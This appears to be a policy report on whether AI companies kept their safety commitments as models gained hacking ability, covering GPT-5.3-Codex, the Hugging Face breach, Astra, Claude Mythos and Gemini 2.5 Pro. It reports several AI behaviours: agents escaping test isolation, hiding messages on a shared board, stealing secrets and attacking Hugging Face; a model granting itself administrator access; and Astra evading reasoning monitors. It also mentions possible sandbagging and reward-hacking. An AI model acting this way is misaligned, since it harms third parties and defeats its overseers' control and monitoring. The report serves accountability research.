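The Future of Life Institute also checks companies against the Seoul pledges, but the result has little effect on their grades. This check is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the ten indicators counted equally, it would make up one-sixtieth of a company's overall grade.

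Outsiders can also compare each version of a framework with the one before. Stelling and colleagues did this for Google DeepMind and found that version 3.0 replaced version 2.0's two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, with a single, less precise one. Google also removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give qualified red teams unredacted versions of its publications.

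A company may weaken the wording of a commitment while its practice stays the same or even improves. But when it gives no reasons for the change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, which Stelling and colleagues cite as proof that companies can be open about such changes.

### Which check suits which commitment

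Outside observers can verify promises to publish most easily, while promises to pause training are the hardest to check. A company that has paused looks the same from outside as one that secretly carries on. To confirm a pause, someone would have to examine the company's computing records or work alongside its researchers. They would also need the test results to judge whether training should have stopped sooner.

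| Commitment | Example for cyber misuse | Who could verify it, and how | What could remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Release a system card with the results of cyber tests | Watchdogs and journalists can check the date and contents. A reviewer with the unredacted version can check that the summary is fair. | Whether the company left out an inconvenient result that the reviewer never saw |
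| Test | Measure a model's full hacking ability before release | Embedded evaluators can read the test records. A government institute can run its own tests on the same model. | Whether the model underperformed on purpose, or better tools would have brought out more |
| Safeguard | Stop ordinary users from getting help with an attack | Independent red-teamers can attack the finished product. Evaluators inside the company can examine blocked requests, missed cases and banned accounts. | Whether attackers have methods that nobody tried, or misuse that nobody noticed |
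| Pause | Stop developing a model until its safeguards are ready | Embedded evaluators can inspect computing records and internal decisions. Employees can report a breach. | Whether the company recognised the danger in time, and whether its reasons for resuming were sound |

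## Were the commitments kept when models reached dangerous cyber capability?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each built a model whose hacking ability reached or approached a level that worried the company. The table shows what each company had promised at the time and whether it kept the promise. "Changed beforehand" means the company had replaced the promise before the model arrived. "Disputed" means the company and informed critics disagree, and no authority is known to have ruled. "Unknown" means the evidence is internal to the company.

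| Case | Promise at the time | Who could confirm it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misuse before release | Outside testers, in part | Kept, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | OpenAI's staff, or California's attorney general | Disputed |
| The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI, and outside investigators in part | Disputed |
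| Astra, August and September 2026 | Safeguards during development | OpenAI | Unknown before 7 August. Kept after that, by OpenAI's own account. |
| | Safeguards before release | Outside testers, in part | Kept, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Claude Mythos and Fable, April to June 2026 | No release of a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures | Nobody, since the promise had gone | Changed beforehand |
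| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Openness about how Google carries out its safety commitments | Anyone | Disputed |
| | A response to the cyber early warning | Google | Unknown |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI anticipated that its models would reach the High threshold. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, from December 2025, reports that its models' score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company began planning as though each new model could reach that threshold.

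On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and treated it as High. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's preset mark on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It did no better than the previous model on the hacking challenges and only slightly better on a test involving flaws in web applications, scoring 90% instead of 87%. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High, but couldn't rule it out.

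The rating brought three main duties under the April 2025 framework:

- security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard
- safeguards against misuse before release
- safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company

OpenAI published evidence on the second duty. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and its monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI itself decided whether these safeguards reduced the risk enough.

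The dispute is about the third duty, misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives its developer or works against it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, notes that cybersecurity is the only area in which a High rating triggers them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The group said this broke OpenAI's framework and therefore SB 53, which had taken effect five weeks earlier.

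*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied the claim, saying it needs these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card.

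OpenAI's framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, which is that a model that could hack and also act alone for a long time might escape OpenAI's controls and monitoring. The next column lists the required safeguards and does not make them conditional on the model being able to act alone.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that a safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it. Another passage supports this reading by listing a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models rated High. But the framework also includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer can use to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm. OpenAI could have used that argument to meet the duty instead of concluding that the duty didn't apply.

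It is also uncertain whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

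Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI could have done so easily. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

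The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No ruling had become public by early December 2026. A similar complaint would now be harder to bring, because OpenAI (2026) moved its legal obligations into the separate Frontier Governance Framework in May.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

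The models were taking a very hard test of hacking skill. Some agents (OpenAI's term for separate running copies of its models) got stuck and began looking for the answers elsewhere. They left messages for one another in shared software, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for the solutions there. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 secrets stored there, such as access credentials.

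OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- In early July, the agents overloaded the shared software until it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also deleted the messages, but the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. The tests resumed, and the agents had built a new board by 8 July.
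- The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity eight days later.

OpenAI had safeguards that might have helped, but it hadn't turned them on. It monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident.

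The incident also exposed a conflict within the framework. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which removes one of the main protections just when the model is making its strongest attempts to break into something. Protection then depends almost entirely on monitoring and on the isolation of the test computers. In July, the isolation failed and there was no monitoring.

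The test itself added to the pressure. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating in similar ways. A developer can therefore make a dangerous test safer by giving models an acceptable way to give up, as well as by containing them more securely.

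### Did the incident break OpenAI's promises?

Several critics thought the research model behind most of the attack had already reached OpenAI's Critical level. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt the model's development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune on 25 July, quotes Calvin's view that it "looks awfully like" the model met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that it met them on a plain reading. The model had worked alone over a weekend and combined several zero-days.

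Johnston also gave the best argument that the Critical threshold was not met. One version of the threshold requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack on Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that takes over the core of an operating system. The other version requires a new strategy against a hardened target, and "hardened" is also open to interpretation.

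OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident under the Preparedness Framework with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was placing at Critical. This implies that it hadn't rated the research model Critical, but OpenAI didn't explain why in that statement.

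After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps were at least as strict as the halt the framework requires. But if the critics are right, the duty to halt began when the model first became capable of such an attack, and OpenAI kept testing it after that point.

The incident also reopened the February argument. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, High for cybersecurity. Since the models had worked alone for days, Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI could no longer easily say that its models lacked long-range autonomy. For internal use, the framework requires these safeguards only in "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could still argue that a test doesn't count. That defence would be weak in practice, because the agents did more damage in a test than most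 models do in ordinary use.

Outsiders have much better evidence here than in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. These inquiries may establish what OpenAI knew and when, but they can't fully settle whether the research model was Critical while the definition of that term remains so open to interpretation.

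### Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the fullest test so far of a promise to stop or slow down.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability and pauses work on Astra that falls short of its new security requirements. |
| 18 August | It reveals a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned run on hold and says it will revise its framework. |
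| 28 August | It restarts the large training run. |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release. |
| 3 September | It releases Astra. |

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. Separately, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

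The first rule requires OpenAI only to specify the standards, not to finish building the protections. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its warning about Astra, so the rule could have allowed a very short halt. Development never stopped completely. OpenAI said on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of tasks were still paused.

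OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and covered certain frontier training, including some of Astra's. It doesn't give exact dates, so this pause may have been partly or wholly over by 7 August. It is easy to confuse with OpenAI's pause on Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements, which is the one clearly related to the Critical warning.

For the second rule, the quality of the safeguards matters more than the length of any pause. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet, encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is more than a company would need to spend just to look careful.

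Some doubt remains about how well the monitors protect against Astra itself. They read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. OpenAI relies mainly on Astra being better behaved, and its tests support that, but the monitors are a weaker backup than they were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

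The biggest gap is before 7 August. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, another internal model from the same family found secret material left behind by other agents and used it to give itself administrator access. So less than three weeks before the warning, a model closely related to Astra was working in an environment it could break out of.

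Under the framework, models "forecasted to reach" Critical also need extra safeguards during development. It is unclear when OpenAI first forecast that Astra would reach Critical, but the company says the warning followed test results from "the past few days". If nobody expected those results, OpenAI may have technically followed its rule while training a dangerous model under weaker safeguards. A developer can avoid this only by testing often during training or by applying the stricter safeguards before a model needs them.

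OpenAI had 27 days between its first warning and the release to strengthen and test Astra's safeguards. Outside firms attacked the safeguards during the preparations, which is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone. But the public had only two days between the Critical finding and the release, and OpenAI published the system card with the model, so outside experts who hadn't worked with the company had no real chance to challenge its reasoning before the release.

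OpenAI lost time and money by slowing down, and it disclosed a rating that invited scrutiny. Both actions are good evidence that the framework, or the alarm over Hugging Face, changed what the company did. The two causes are hard to separate because OpenAI had already been tightening its research security after the break-in, and it might have acted much less firmly on Astra's test results alone.

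### Has OpenAI published its new framework?

OpenAI hadn't published a replacement for the April 2025 framework by early December. On 18 August, it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one.

OpenAI has announced parts of the new approach separately. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, introduced on 9 November as a way to track and stop AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections at each stage from research to public release. Outsiders can learn more about current practice from these posts, but describing a practice doesn't commit OpenAI to continuing it.

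OpenAI released Astra in September and the two GPT-6.2 models in November, and it considers all three Critical. It judged Astra under a framework that it had already called insufficient for what was coming. The delay in updating that framework is understandable if the company is still learning what works, but until the update, OpenAI has no published level above Critical for a more dangerous model.

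### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

For Anthropic, this question arose in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. About two months earlier, the company had dropped its promise not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures, and its rewritten policy sets no cyber threshold either. Because the promise was no longer in force, Anthropic neither kept nor broke it with Mythos.

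Three different things limited access to the models over the next few months.

| Decision | Limit | What set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| April: Mythos Preview | Only selected defenders and software providers could use it. | Anthropic's judgement |
| June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public got the version with strong safeguards, and trusted organisations got the other. | Anthropic's judgement |
| 12 June: suspension | Nobody could use either model. | A US Commerce Department order, and Anthropic's inability to check users' nationality |
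| 30 June: controls lifted | Anthropic could offer the models again, with an extra classifier for Fable 5. | The government's decision and Anthropic's safeguards |

Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview supports its argument that a company can act responsibly without a binding rule. It kept its most capable cyber model from the public although no threshold in its scaling policy required this. OpenAI had a detailed threshold for Astra and still released it to the public, with safeguards, within a month of its first warning.

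Anthropic was as free to relax its limits as it had been to impose them. About two months later, it offered a public model with the same underlying abilities, and a later version let ordinary users search source code for flaws. These may have been good decisions, since defenders also needed the models. But without a threshold, outsiders couldn't know in advance what evidence would make Anthropic wait longer, or judge afterwards whether it had waited long enough.

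Anthropic's separate compliance framework does rate cyber ability, and SB 53 requires the company to follow it. This framework may have influenced the releases, but outsiders can't confirm that without access to Anthropic's internal assessments, so the framework is a poor substitute for a public threshold.

The government's order was the only limit that Anthropic couldn't set aside, and the easiest to verify, because every customer lost access. But it was a crude measure because it barred foreign nationals rather than restricting what the models would help people do. If Anthropic had found a way to check nationality, a foreign hospital's security team would still have lost access, while an American criminal could have kept it.

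A company that wants to avoid such orders has a good reason to verify its users and to agree in advance with the government on what should trigger a restriction. A public cyber threshold would have given them a starting point for that agreement.

### Google's early warning and late report

Google's case is older and concerns a less capable model, but it shows how a promise to publish can fail when it has no deadline. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. The first card was short and didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

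A fuller version later that spring disclosed that the model had set off Google's early warning for cyber attacks but had not reached the cyber capability level itself. Google said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Its framework called for this kind of response, but outsiders couldn't check how much of it Google carried out.

Critics objected mainly to the delay in publishing the safety report. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at Seoul. Google had promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments and to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing its models. The signatories argued that a safety report is of little use to the public if it is published after the model is released.

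Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had earlier said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became more widely available. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, which supports Google's position. But the distinction between experimental and finished means little for safety once anyone can use the model, because attackers can use an experimental model too. The early warning would have been most useful to defenders on the day of release.

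Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a model card and a separate report on its Frontier Safety Framework results around the time of the launch. The separate report also made it easier to tell whether a model had set off an early warning or crossed a capability level.

SB 53 has since made a delay like the one in 2025 riskier, because it requires a large developer to publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still argue that an experimental release doesn't count, but that would be hard to argue for a model that anyone can use through a free app.
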